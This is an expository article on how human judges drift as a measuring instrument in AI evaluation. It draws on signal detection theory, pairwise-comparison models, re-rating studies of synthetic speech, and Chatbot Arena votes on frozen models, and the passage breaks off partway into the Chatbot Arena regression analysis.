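# Human judges as a drifting instrument in AI evaluation

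## Human judgement as a measuring instrument

Human evaluation measures an AI system by people's verdicts. Listeners rate synthetic speech on a scale from 1 to 5. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website, compare answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one, or declare both bad. In a Turing test, an interrogator reads replies and tries to work out which came from a machine. Developers train models on verdicts like these, and buyers pick models from leaderboards that count them. In each case people are the measuring instrument, and like a thermometer, they can give a different reading when the thing they measure hasn't changed.

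Suppose a laboratory shows people short texts, one at a time, and asks whether a person or an AI wrote each one. In the first year, readers take the model's texts for human 20% of the time. A year later, the figure is 10%. The developer may have altered the model in a way that made its writing easier to recognise. That would be a *model change*, a real change in the outputs of the system under evaluation. Or readers may have seen so much AI text by then that they had become suspicious of every text, and would also have taken the first year's texts for human only 10% of the time. That would be *judge drift*, a change over time in how people judge that produces different verdicts on the same material.

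Complaints that a chatbot "got dumber" are ambiguous in the same way. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) point out in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* that people would make the same complaints whether the product got worse or they became more demanding. It is impossible to tell from ordinary use which has happened, because the model behind a product name, the people who complain and the questions they ask can all change at once.

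### Evidence and criterion

Signal detection theory, which took its modern form in the early 1950s, addresses part of this problem. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, traces the root idea to Gustav Fechner, who in 1860 treated a sensation as a noisy measurement. Someone who repeatedly lifts weights of 20 and 18 grams will occasionally judge the lighter one heavier. Fechner attributed such errors to random noise in the nervous system, which sometimes makes the lighter weight feel heavier, rather than to guessing. On this account, the frequency of errors measures the distance between the two sensations in units of the noise.

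When a reader sorts texts into human and AI, each text leaves an impression of how machine-like it is. The theory represents that impression as a point on a line that only the reader has access to. AI texts fall further to the right on average, but the points vary because some people write stiffly, some AI texts are loose and odd, and the reader's attention fluctuates. The points for each kind of text form a bell curve, and the two curves overlap, so no cut-off separates them cleanly. The reader still has to choose a cut-off, called the *criterion*, and calls every text to the right of it AI.

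Two rates describe the result completely. The *hit rate* H is the share of AI texts that the reader calls AI, and the *false-alarm rate* F is the share of human texts that the reader calls AI. The model's pass rate, which fell from 20% to 10%, is 1 − H. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives an example in which the left-hand curve is centred at 0, the right-hand curve is centred at 2, both have a standard deviation of 1, and the criterion is at 0.5. Then 93% of the right-hand curve and 31% of the left-hand curve lie beyond the criterion. Moving the criterion left raises both rates, and moving it right lowers both. H can rise while F falls only if the curves overlap less.

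From the two rates come two measures:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a distance along a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. *Sensitivity*, d′ (read "d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves in units of the judge's own noise. A judge with a d′ of 0 cannot tell the two kinds of text apart. The measure c is the criterion's position relative to the midpoint between the curves, where the judge favours neither verdict. A judge with a negative c says "AI" on weak evidence, and a judge with a positive c needs strong evidence to say it.

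Wixted shows why the percentage of correct answers is a poor substitute for d′. Two people take a memory test with faces they have seen before and faces they have not. One recognises 84% of the old faces but also mistakes 16% of the new ones for old. The other recognises 98% of the old faces but mistakes half of the new ones for old. Both have a d′ of 2.0, but the second person says "old" more readily (c = −1 against c = 0). Their overall accuracy is 74%, against 84% for the first person, which makes their memory look worse. This comparison requires testing both kinds of face. If a judge sees only AI texts and calls every one of them AI, we can't tell whether the perfect score comes from skill or from a habit of answering "AI".

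### How a pass rate can halve

In the laboratory example, readers in year one call 80% of AI texts AI and 20% of human texts AI, the latter being the false-alarm rate. Since z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.20) is −0.84, d′ is 1.68 and c is 0. In year two, they call 90% of AI texts and 34% of human texts AI. Since z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.34) is −0.41, d′ is now 1.69 and c is −0.43.

The readers' sensitivity has not changed. If the texts are of the same kind as before, the readers have become more suspicious of both human and AI texts. Their criterion has dropped from 0.84 to 0.41 units above the typical human text. With equal numbers of AI and human texts, their overall accuracy has slipped from 80% to 78%, even though the model appears to have done worse that year.

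Other false-alarm rates would tell quite different stories with the same headline. In every row below, the year-two pass rate is 10%.

| Share of human texts called AI in year two | d′ | c | Compared with year one (d′ 1.68, c 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.56 | 0.00 | AI texts much easier to tell from human ones |
| 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 | easier to tell apart, and readers quicker to say "AI" |
| 34% | 1.69 | −0.43 | equally easy to tell apart, readers quicker to say "AI" |
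| 50% | 1.28 | −0.64 | harder to tell apart, readers much quicker to say "AI" |

In the last row, the model's pass rate has halved even though its texts have become harder to tell from human ones. If an evaluator publishes a pass rate without the matching rate for human texts, readers can't rule out that the same thing has happened.

Mistakes of this sort have practical consequences outside AI. Factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as their shift goes on, and Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a change in the inspectors' criterion. Remedies for a changed criterion would not help an inspector whose sensitivity had declined. In the 1940s, radiologists were puzzled that colleagues classified the same X-ray differently. Part of the reason was that they wanted different amounts of evidence before calling an image positive.

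However, "more suspicious" is only one possible interpretation of the numbers. Witt, Taylor and colleagues show this in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, using the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which small tails at the ends of a line make it look longer or shorter depending on their direction. They simulated ten observers who classified lines of 5 and 7 centimetres as short or long. The tails stretched or shrank the perceived length by 13%, and the observers kept their criterion at 6 centimetres throughout. The illusion affected only how long the lines looked, yet it changed c and not d′. This happened because the tails shifted both curves along the axis together, which produces the same hits and false alarms as moving the criterion in the opposite direction.

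A c of −0.43 could mean that readers need less evidence than before to call a text machine-written, or that all prose has come to look more machine-made to them. Either would be judge drift, and the difference may not matter much to an evaluator. But the texts may have changed instead. If people and models had both started writing in a more machine-like way, by the same amount, unchanged readers would produce the same rates.

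The formulas assume that both curves are normal and equally wide. Analysts can test this assumption with graded confidence ratings but not with yes-or-no verdicts. Equal width is often doubtful, and unequal widths matter most when the criterion moves, as it does here. Suppose the curve for AI texts is one and a half times as wide as the curve for human texts, and readers lower their criterion as in the example, so that F rises from 0.20 to 0.34. H then rises only from 0.80 to 0.87, and the formula gives a d′ of 1.54 instead of 1.68, so an analyst would report a small loss of sensitivity even though sensitivity had not changed.

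### Two texts at once

One way to get rid of the criterion is to change the task. In a *forced choice* the judge sees one AI text and one human text together and must pick out the AI one. The judge needs no cut-off, only a comparison between two impressions, and the proportion of correct choices, PC, gives sensitivity directly:

d′ = √2 · z(PC)

The √2 is there because the judge now compares two noisy impressions, and the difference between them has √2 times the spread of either one. Solved for the proportion of correct choices, the formula predicts that the readers of year one, with a d′ of 1.68, would choose correctly in about 88% of pairs, as would the readers of year two. If the laboratory had used pairs from the start, it would have recorded the same pass rate, about 12%, in both years.

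By the same arithmetic, an evaluator who showed single texts in year one and pairs in year two would see the pass rate drop from 20% to 12% with no change in the model, the readers or their criterion. Pass rates from the two formats are comparable only after both are converted to d′.

Forced choice does not remove every bias, since a judge may favour the first or second answer. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, ran a version of the Turing test in which human and language-model interrogators saw pairs of answers, one after the other. GPT-4 as judge strongly favoured the first answer (c = −0.72 when its task was to find the AI answer), while people showed no such bias. Randomising the order stops this bias from favouring one source, but the judge still makes more errors and so appears less sensitive.

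### What a change in sensitivity leaves open

It is tempting to conclude that c belongs to the judges and d′ to the model, so that one should ignore the first and track the second. This does not work. Written out, sensitivity is

d′ = (average evidence from AI texts − average evidence from human texts) / noise

and each of the three terms can change. Say d′ falls by half, from 1.68 to 0.84. The model may have closed half of the distance to human writing. Or the model may be the same, and the *comparison material*, the human-made texts against which readers judge it, may have moved half of the way towards the model, for instance because the writers now draft with AI tools. Or all the texts may be as they were, and the readers' noise may have doubled because the laboratory hired people in a hurry. In all of these cases d′ comes out at 0.84, and if readers keep their criterion midway between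 the two curves, the hit rate (66%) and the false-alarm rate (34%) are identical too. The line of evidence itself also belongs to the reader, so a reader who starts attending to a useless feature brings the two averages together without any change in the texts.

In a recent example from Zhao and colleagues, interrogators read short stories about deception, irony or misunderstanding, each followed by one human and one AI answer. When the AI was GPT-4, interrogators who had to find the AI answer reached a d′ of 1.36. In a separate series of studies with GPT-5, the d′ was 0.77. The obvious explanation is that GPT-5 writes more like a person, and evidence that doesn't depend on human judges supports it. A statistical classifier using features such as length, typos and punctuation separated human from GPT-4 answers with 98% accuracy, and human from GPT-5 answers with 93%.

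But 93% is still substantial, and GPT-5, as the judge of the second set, reached a d′ of 2.09, so the texts still contained information and people were missing much of it. In the first series, people had relied mostly on length, which was an excellent clue because GPT-4 wrote longer answers than people did. GPT-5 mostly did not, and people made only modest use of the remaining clues, such as dense punctuation and the absence of typos. The drop from 1.36 to 0.77 therefore reflects both a change in the texts and readers' failure to find the new clues, and the human verdicts alone are not enough to determine how much each contributed. The drop may also depend on who was reading. People who used chatbots more often were better at finding GPT-5's answers, whereas chatbot use had made no difference with GPT-4.

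Judges can also improve quickly. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) asked 32 US intelligence analysts to sort photographs from AI-generated images, gave them half an hour of instruction on the typical flaws of such images, and tested them again. Their accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from a baseline of 72%, mainly because they mistook fewer real photographs for AI images. The group was small, and half an hour of expert tuition is not the same as two years of casual exposure. Still, an evaluator who had used these analysts to test one image generator before the training and an equally good one after it would have concluded that the second produced worse images. Kamali and colleagues could avoid that mistake because they divided the images into two sets. One group of analysts saw the first set before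 training and the second set after it, and the other group saw them in the reverse order, so both untrained and trained analysts judged every image.

The general remedy is to keep some of the material the same from one period to the next. An *anchor* is an unchanged item or system that people judge again in a later period, so that any change in their verdicts on it measures judge drift. The laboratory would keep its human and AI texts from year one and mix them with the new ones in year two without telling the readers. If readers now label 90% of the old AI texts and 34% of the old human texts as AI, the readers account for the whole change. If the figures for the old texts are still 80% and 20%, the readers have not changed and the new texts must differ from the old ones.

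Intermediate results can be divided on the z scale into a change in the readers and a change in the model. Suppose readers now call 85% of the old AI texts AI, up from 80%, and call 90% of the new AI texts AI. The difference between z(0.80) and z(0.85) is 0.19 units, which comes from the readers. The difference between z(0.85) and z(0.90) is another 0.25 units, which comes from the model. This calculation assumes that the readers' change affects old and new texts equally, which evaluators should not take for granted. The assumption would fail if readers had learned the tics of one particular old model. Having every version judged in every period helps to check for this. The stored human texts are as necessary as the stored AI texts, because without them a change in the comparison material would be mistaken for something else.

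A whole system can also serve as an anchor if it is a *frozen model*, one whose version is fixed. Vendors may change the model behind a product name, but some offer dated snapshots that they promise not to alter, and anyone can store a model whose weights are public.

### Preference has no zero

Much of AI evaluation asks which answer is better, and there the notions of hit and false alarm lose their grip, because no hidden fact makes one vote correct. The idea of noisy impressions carries over all the same. It arrived early, in 1927, when Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, considered people who compare specimens of handwriting. The same person gives different verdicts on the same pair on different days, so the perceived excellence of a specimen must fluctuate around some typical value S. If x₁₂ is the z-value of the share of comparisons that specimen 1 wins, then

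S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ · √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

where the σ's are the sizes of the two fluctuations and r is the correlation between them. With equal and unrelated fluctuations, and σ as the unit of measurement, this shrinks to S₁ − S₂ = √2 · x₁₂. It is the forced-choice formula again, and for the same reason: the judge picks the higher of two noisy impressions.

Leaderboards tend to use a close relative, the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every item a positive strength π and sets the probability that i beats j at

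p = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

so that an item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 in 75% of comparisons. With λ for the logarithm of π, the log-odds of a win equal λᵢ − λⱼ, a plain difference as in Thurstone's version. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to a 1928 paper by Ernst Zermelo on chess, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry unknowingly repeated in 1952; the Elo ratings of chess players are closely related. The two models differ in the shape of the curve that turns a gap into a probability, and in practice they usually fit data about equally well.

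Both measure only relative strength. Strengths of 30 and 10 yield the same 75% as strengths of 3 and 1. Multiplying every π by ten, or adding the same amount to every λ or S, changes no predicted vote, so the scale has distances but no zero. *Comparative judgments as an alternative to ratings* (Böckenholt, 2004) points out that people may judge one item better than another even when neither is attractive. If all the models on a leaderboard improved by the same amount, or all the judges became harder to please, the head-to-head votes would look the same as before.

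Evaluators can partly avoid judge drift by asking for *relative verdicts*, on which of two items is better or more human, because these do not depend on a standard in the judge's head. Thurstone observed that a person in a generous mood sees a little more excellence than usual in both specimens, so the difference between them does not change. He also noted that the origin of the scale is arbitrary, so any specimen can be set as zero. If a leaderboard uses a frozen model as this anchor, the distance of new models from it remains meaningful over the years.

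Pairwise comparison protects only partly against drift, because Thurstone's scale uses the judges' own noise as its unit. A model that wins 75% of comparisons leads by 0.95 units. If that noise doubles, because judges are inattentive or cannot assess the questions, the same model wins only 63%. The ranking stays the same but the lead appears to halve, and a reader of the leaderboard might well infer that the weaker model was catching up.

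To say whether an answer is any good takes something that pairwise strengths leave out. Chen and colleagues add it in the form of an acceptance threshold, r. The judge perceives two answers of quality qₐ and q_b, and rejects both when even the better one falls short:

"both are bad" if max(qₐ, q_b) < r

"Both are bad" is an *absolute verdict*, which means that the judge compares one item, or a pair as a whole, with a standard they have in mind. A rating from 1 to 5 is also an absolute verdict, but it has four thresholds instead of one.

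A made-up case shows how differently the two sorts of verdict respond. Let the perceived quality of two models' answers average 1.5 and 1.0, each with a noise of 1. With the threshold at 0.5, judges reject both answers about 5% of the time. Raise it to 1.0 and they reject both about 15% of the time, three times as often, for the very same answers. Asked to pick the better answer every time, they would choose the stronger model in 64% of pairs before and after. (When judges may opt out by rejecting both, the share of the remaining votes can shift somewhat, because a stricter threshold removes pairs in which both answers looked poor, and those need not divide like the rest.)

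A change in r is the counterpart of a change in criterion, and is just as easy to misread. Chen and colleagues list other changes that could raise the share of rejections for a fixed pair of models. Judges may scrutinise the answers more closely and find more flaws, which lowers q but leaves r the same. Chen and colleagues count this as a change in the judge too. But the judges may also be typing harder questions, or the website may have altered its interface. A frozen model is a weaker anchor than a stored text because its answers can change with the questions, even though its weights stay the same. Standards can also loosen. The same paper cites an online labour market where average feedback scores rose sharply over time with no matching rise in the quality of the work.

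### Changed minds, changed pools, changed company

If the conditions of judging stay the same, a shift in the verdicts on an anchor shows that something about the judges has changed, but not that any person has changed their mind. The members of the *judge pool*, the group from which an evaluation draws its judges at a given time, change over time. For example, a website may attract enthusiasts first and sceptics later. Research on product reviews has long explained falling ratings in the same way, since early buyers tend to like a product more than later buyers do.

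Records that link each verdict to the person who gave it are needed to distinguish turnover among judges from drift in individual judges' standards. If judges adapt to better AI, the same person will rate an unchanged item more harshly over time, whereas turnover alone would leave each person's verdicts on it the same. Newcomers who are harsh from their first vote are more difficult to interpret, because they may be a different sort of person from earlier judges, or similar people who have spent the past year using better chatbots elsewhere.

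Turnover among judges can also look like a loss of sensitivity. In a hypothetical pool, every judge has a d′ of 1.68 and a c of 0. In the pool that replaces it, every judge still has a d′ of 1.68, but half are very quick to say "AI" (c = −0.8) and half are very slow (c = +0.8). An analyst who combines all the new pool's verdicts before applying the formula gets H = 0.73 and F = 0.27, and therefore a d′ of 1.24, even though each judge is as sensitive as before and only their criteria differ more. Stanislaw and Todorov accordingly advise against merging people's data unless their biases and sensitivities are comparable, but this is hard to follow on a platform where most visitors vote once or twice.

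The remaining influence is the other items a judge has seen. In *When one graph judgment leads to another* (Guthrie and Bishara, 2025), 91 students judged from graphs of a patient's cholesterol whether a drug had raised it. The students received feedback on the first 18 graphs of a block, in which the drug had a real effect in 16, 9 or 2 cases. In the following 108 graphs, it had an effect in exactly half. The early mix still had a large effect on the students' bias in those later graphs. A change in the share of AI items within a test can likewise move the criterion. The influence may be brief, as when a brilliant answer makes the next one look dull, or build up slowly from everything a person has encountered in the category, forming what psychologists call an adaptation level.

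When an old model's answer serves as an anchor, judges see it alongside better answers in year two than in year one. If they mark it down in year two, the cause may be the other answers in that session rather than a lasting change in what they expect from AI. To tell the two apart, an evaluator has to control, or at least record, what each judge saw just before the anchor, and compare verdicts on it after strong answers with verdicts after weak ones.

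## Speech synthesis: old recordings scored again years later

A recording of a synthetic voice does not change over time. Speech researchers have kept thousands of these recordings, along with listeners' original scores, and have sometimes asked new listeners to score them again. Most of the recordings come from the Blizzard Challenge, an annual comparison of text-to-speech systems that began in 2005.

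*Measuring a decade of progress in Text-to-Speech* (King, 2014) describes how the Challenge works. The organisers give every team the same recordings of one speaker, because listeners might otherwise favour a system just for its voice. The teams, usually 10 to 20, spend a few months building synthesisers from these recordings. They then synthesise sentences they haven't seen before, and the organisers play the results to typically more than 500 listeners.

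In the naturalness test, a listener hears one sentence at a time and gives it an absolute rating from 1 ("completely unnatural") to 5 ("completely natural"). The system's *mean opinion score* (MOS) is the average of its ratings. The test also includes recordings of the human speaker.

### Old systems as benchmarks

The Blizzard Challenge organisers realised early that they could not compare scores from different years. King and Karaiskos (2009), in *The Blizzard Challenge 2009*, explain that listeners adjust their use of the five-point scale to the range of speech they hear. Human recordings can fix the top of the scale, but the rest depends only on the competing systems. When one team withdrew after the 2009 listening test, King and Karaiskos therefore kept its scores in the published results.

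To link the years, the organisers re-entered old systems as benchmarks. One of them, Festival, joined together fragments of recorded speech. Another, HTS 2005, generated speech from a statistical model. Their naturalness scores in English were as follows:

| | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human speaker | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| Festival | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| HTS 2005 | – | 2.9 | 2.7 |

The order was the same every year, but Festival's score moved by as much as 0.4 points, and its lead over HTS 2005 shrank from 0.4 to 0.2. The benchmarks were imperfect anchors because the organisers applied each one's method to the current year's voice recordings and used new test sentences and listeners each time. King and Karaiskos therefore thought a system's rank relative to the benchmarks might carry over from one year to the next, but advised against comparing the scores themselves.

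The benchmarks did show that one part of the test had become easier. In that part, listeners typed out meaningless sentences to check how intelligible each voice was. Between 2008 and 2009, the share of words they got wrong fell from 35% to 25% for Festival, from 33% to 23% for HTS 2005 and from 22% to 14% for the human speaker. The organisers had used simpler sentences in 2009. Without the benchmarks, a reader could have mistaken the lower error rates of that year's entries for progress in speech synthesis.

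### Twelve years of voices in one test

Cooper and Yamagishi (2021), in *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?*, put 187 systems into a single listening test. The test included entries to six Blizzard Challenges between 2008 and 2016 and to three Voice Conversion Challenges, similar events for software that makes one person's speech sound like another's. It also included voices from ESPnet, an open-source toolkit, and human recordings. Each of the 304 listeners rated one sample from every system on a scale of 1 to 5.

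They then compared the new system averages with the original ones for each challenge. The correlations were between 0.91 and 0.99, so listeners put the systems in much the same order as before. But a correlation ignores any shift that affects all systems equally, and would still be 1 if every system had lost one point. The root-mean-square difference reflects such shifts. It ranged from 0.09 points for the ESPnet voices to 0.77 for the 2018 Voice Conversion Challenge, which is a large difference on a scale that spans only four points.

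The age of the recordings explains these differences poorly. For the Blizzard entries, the difference rises from 0.33 points for 2008 to 0.76 for 2011 and then falls to 0.40 for 2016, while the largest difference of all belongs to recordings that were only about three years old. If listeners had become steadily harder to please since 2008, the oldest scores should have moved the most. (A root-mean-square difference has no sign, so it doesn't show whether scores went up or down.)

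The later test differed in other ways too. Its listeners were native speakers of Japanese rating English speech, its scale ran from "very bad" to "very good", and all its audio had a sampling rate of 16 kHz. Cooper and Yamagishi point to earlier evidence that Japanese and English listeners' ratings correlate strongly, but again, one group could still be harsher. The score of the best synthesiser of 2009 fell from 4.2 to 3.87. Human speech also scored lower. The speaker of 2009 had received 4.9, while human recordings from the Blizzard Challenges now averaged 4.36 for news sentences and 4.09 for sentences from books. The new question and the new listeners seem likelier causes of this second drop than competition from better synthesisers, because human speech was still among the best in the test.

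Scores for individual recordings were much less reliable than scores for whole systems. Each recording received only eight ratings, and the correlations between old and new scores went as low as 0.55. An anchor made of a few recordings would therefore be noisy.

The single test was better suited to comparing old systems with new ones, because the same people judged all of them under the same conditions. It did not show steady progress. The best Blizzard entry from 2016 scored 3.63, significantly below the 4.01 of the best entry from 2013, probably because the teams in those two years worked from different voice recordings. After Cooper and Yamagishi adjusted for how much each listener liked a given year's voice, the gap between the best synthesiser and human speech did narrow over time, apart from an unusually good entry in 2010.

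### The other voices in the test

Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022), in *Back to the Future*, took three systems from the 2013 Blizzard Challenge, the best of each older technology, and had listeners rate them beside four modern systems that used neural networks. The older systems scored a full point lower than they had in 2013, but their order was unchanged. The same split between stable relative judgments and shifting absolute ones appears in votes on chatbots. However, two of the older systems that had differed significantly in 2013 no longer did, because the presence of much better voices had pushed their scores closer together.

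The lost point could have come from the nine years between the tests or from the change in the other systems being rated. Le Maguer, King and Harte then ran four experiments that repeated and extended the 2013 test. ADAPT's *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric*, a summary from the research centre where two of them worked, reports that scores were sensitive to the presence of both worse and better systems.

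One source of this sensitivity is *range-equalizing bias*: listeners tend to use the whole scale, however good or bad the samples are. On this account, all four thresholds between scores on a five-point scale move with the samples in the test.

To measure the effect, Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, started with 187 systems and had listeners rate the top half by original score, then the top quarter, and so on down to 11 systems, five of which were human speech. Each listener took part in only one test and heard about the same number of samples.

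| Systems in the test | Listeners | Largest fall from original score | Pairs among the top 11 that differed significantly | Rank correlation with original scores, top 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 187 (original) | 304 | – | 2 | – |
| 93 | 64 | 1.05 | 11 | 0.83 |
| 46 | 64 | 1.11 | 17 | 0.68 |
| 23 | 48 | 0.89 | 25 | 0.63 |
| 11 | 24 | 1.28 | 25 | 0.31 |

In the original test, nobody gave a 1 to any sample from the top 11 systems, but listeners who heard only those 11 gave many 1s. These listeners still gave more high ratings than low ones, so they had not fully adjusted to the narrower range of quality. The narrower tests also showed differences between systems that the wide test had not shown. The ranking changed so much because most of the top 11 had originally scored too close together for their order to be meaningful.

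The largest falls in the table are the worst cases and a poor guide to the average system. Switching to native English speakers as listeners may also have contributed to them, and Cooper and Yamagishi did not repeat the full 187-system test with these listeners. In all four new tests, the system that fell furthest was an entry to the 2011 Blizzard Challenge. All entries to that challenge used one speaker's voice, which English speakers may have liked less than Japanese listeners had. Still, the other systems in the test must explain a good part of the falls, because the systems near the bottom of each test lost most, while some of the strongest gained slightly, by 0.15 points at most.

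Stretching the scale between the best and worst voices can't fully explain the result of Le Maguer and colleagues, however, because Blizzard tests already had human speech at the top. The modern systems filled the gap between human speech and the old synthesisers, which could lower the old systems' scores if listeners also try to spread their ratings evenly over the five grades. In a made-up test of ten voices, a listener who used each grade equally often would give a 5 to the best two and a 4 to the next two, including an old system in third place. If the test gained five new systems that were better than the old one but worse than human speech, the old system would be eighth out of fifteen. Each grade would then cover three voices, so the old system would get a 3. Real listeners follow such a rule only loosely, but the example shows how a system's score can fall even when the best and worst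 voices stay the same.

Published scores may be falling for similar reasons. Tacotron 2, a well-known synthesiser, had a mean opinion score of 4.53 in the paper that introduced it in 2018, 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in a 2022 study. Cooper and Yamagishi stress that these scores are not properly comparable, because the listeners, sentences and training data all differed. They suspect that researchers have unintentionally narrowed the range of quality in their tests by comparing the system with ever better rivals.

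### The same test within a year

Camp, Kenter and colleagues (2023), in *MOS vs. AB*, isolated the effect of time by repeating old listening tests at Google, where they worked. In October and November 2022, they reran a selection of the many crowdsourced tests Google had run between September 2021 and September 2022, using the same recordings, questions and scales. Each MOS test contained about a thousand recordings from a single system, with one rating each, so no other system in the test could affect the scores.

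On average the scores changed by 0.015 points (95% confidence interval ±0.021), so Camp and colleagues found no sign of drift. They had expected none, because they had chosen a period short enough that advances in synthesis should not affect the scores.

Individual tests varied more than this average suggests. The usual standard error of a mean is

SE = σ / √n

where σ is the spread of the ratings and n is their number. If two runs of a test have the same true mean, the expected gap between their scores is 2·SE/√π. For the MOS tests the usual formula predicted an average gap of 0.024 points, but the real gap was 0.068, or 2.83 times as large. Camp and colleagues also studied side-by-side tests, in which listeners hear two samples and say which is better and by how much. There the usual formula was too optimistic by a factor of 1.67.

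The formula assumes that ratings are independent, but one listener rates many recordings, and a harsh listener rates all of them harshly. Camp and colleagues corrected for this with cluster bootstrapping, which resamples whole listeners instead of single ratings. This method predicted an average gap of 0.069 for the MOS tests, almost exactly what they observed. When they shuffled the ratings among listeners, the estimates dropped back to about the old level, which confirmed that the extra uncertainty came from the listeners.

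An error of this size could easily produce a false report of judge drift. If an anchor's score fell by 0.1 points between two such tests, the usual formula would give a standard error of about 0.03 for the difference, and the fall would look highly significant. The variation that Camp and colleagues observed implies a standard error of about 0.085, which makes a fall of 0.1 unremarkable. A thousand ratings contained about as much information as 120 independent ones. Finding more listeners helps more than collecting more ratings from the same ones, particularly in MOS tests. For the same reason, the smallest of the zooming-in tests, in which 24 listeners each rated 16 samples per system, calls for some caution.

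### How much of the fall is time?

The one-point drop in the 2013 systems' scores probably came mostly from a change in the other systems tested alongside them. The zooming-in tests indicate that such a change can move a system's score by about a point, whereas Camp and colleagues saw almost no movement when the other systems stayed the same. The re-rating of 187 systems also supports this explanation, since the size of the score change did not grow with the age of the recordings.

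A slower drift could still have contributed. The confidence interval reported by Camp and colleagues includes a decline of up to 0.036 points between the first and second runs. If the original tests were spread evenly over their year, the runs were seven or eight months apart on average, and a decline at that pace would add up to about half a point in nine years. That is the upper limit, and the best estimate is much closer to zero, but a one-year study is too short to rule out a gradual change over a decade. Listeners' standards could also change in jumps, for instance when a much better voice assistant comes into everyday use.

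Changes in the judge pool can also affect scores, though one of the most obvious, a shift in the balance of men and women, has only a small effect. *MOS-Bias* (2026) reanalysed the ratings of the 187 systems and found that women rated the systems about 0.1 points lower than men did. Replacing an all-male panel with an all-female one would account for only a tenth of the fall.

### A hidden reference and fixed anchors

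If the other samples determine how listeners use a scale, an evaluator can try to keep some of those samples constant. This is the idea behind MUSHRA (multiple stimuli with hidden reference and anchor), an international standard for testing audio compression. *Macedonian Speech Synthesis for Assistive Technology Applications* (2022) describes the procedure. The listener hears an original recording, labelled as the reference, and rates several processed versions of it together on a scale from 0 to 100. The set also includes an unlabelled copy of the original, which should score near the top, and one or more deliberately degraded copies as low anchors, typically with all frequencies above 3.5 or 7 kHz filtered out.

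Listeners can compare the versions directly, and the hidden reference and the anchors give the scale the same fixed points in every test. But Cooper and Yamagishi cite an experiment in which researchers kept the MUSHRA anchors constant and varied the other samples. Scores still depended on whether most of the samples were good or bad, as in the made-up case of the fifteen voices.

A muffled recording is a sensible low anchor for tests of compression, which often damages high frequencies, but it has little in common with the misplaced stress or flat intonation of synthetic speech. Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* that no true MUSHRA test for text-to-speech exists, because there are no suitable anchors, and that the tests that go by that name are as relative as MOS. ADAPT's summary had recommended MUSHRA as a more robust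 alternative until something better was available, so opinion of it seems to have cooled, even though Le Maguer worked on both.

Another option is to test each system alone. *MUSHRA-1S* (2025) did this with speech codecs, which compress and restore audio. With a fixed low anchor, most codecs scored within 1.4 points of their ordinary MUSHRA scores on a 100-point scale. Scores like these should be easier to compare over time because there are no competing systems to change. But most of the remaining differences were statistically significant, and one codec did worse relative to two others when listeners heard it alone. This happened again when the researchers repeated the test.

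### Advice in 2025 and 2026

Specialists no longer dispute the limits of MOS, which *Hot topics in speech synthesis evaluation* (Bailly, André and colleagues, 2025) treats as established. The paper argues that general-purpose evaluation of the best systems has become "untenable". Listeners rating isolated sentences can no longer tell current synthetic speech from human recordings, although comparing versions of the same sentence still reveals flaws. Bailly and colleagues want tests suited to how a voice will be used, such as whether it responds quickly enough in conversation or stays consistent through a whole audiobook.

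*Position* (2025), a paper on responsible evaluation of text-to-speech, also warns that scores are bunching at the top of the scale and calls for careful calibration of raters. Bunching makes drift harder to detect, because once a voice scores close to 5, neither a real improvement nor a more generous listener can raise its score much.

Many researchers therefore prefer relative verdicts. Camp and colleagues found that a direct side-by-side test gave more repeatable results than the difference between two separate MOS tests, especially for systems of similar quality. *From Scores to Preferences* (2025) similarly converts old MOS ratings into pairs and keeps only which sample scored higher, so that datasets with different scoring standards can be combined into a benchmark for automatic quality models. Like other relative verdicts, these pairs don't show the overall level of quality.

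Under the guidelines by Cooper and colleagues, researchers who still use MOS should report the exact question, the scale, and the number of listeners and samples, and should never compare their score with one from another paper. To find out whether their system is better than an older one, they should put both in the same test. This shows which system today's listeners prefer, but to find out whether listeners have changed, researchers would have to repeat the old test with only its original systems.

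## Chatbot Arena: votes on models that did not change

Chatbot Arena has collected votes on the same pairs of language models over many months. Each voter compares only two answers, so there are no other systems in the comparison to influence the vote, as there were in the speech tests.

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a site where a visitor types any question and two anonymous models answer it side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before pressing one of four buttons: the left answer is better, the right answer is better, "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a model's reputation can't influence the verdict. The designers chose comparisons over scores because a large crowd of strangers would be unlikely to share a grading standard. But to press "both are bad", a voter still needs a standard for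 what counts as good enough.

### Following a pair over time

Chen and colleagues analysed the site's public log of about 1.8 million votes. They kept votes on frozen models: 33 versions that vendors identify by date or release number, such as gpt-4-0314, and 73 models with public weights. They left out 23 names, such as gemini-pro, because the model behind the name could change. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models, from May 2023 to August 2024.

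They then used a regression to test whether even the better of two answers fell below the voter's threshold r more often as time went on:

B = αₚ + β · (months since May 2023) + error

where B is 1 for a "both are bad" vote and 0 for any other. Each pair p has its own starting level αₚ, known as a fixed effect, because voters reject two weak models more often than two strong ones. The slope β therefore depends only on how verdicts on the same pair change.

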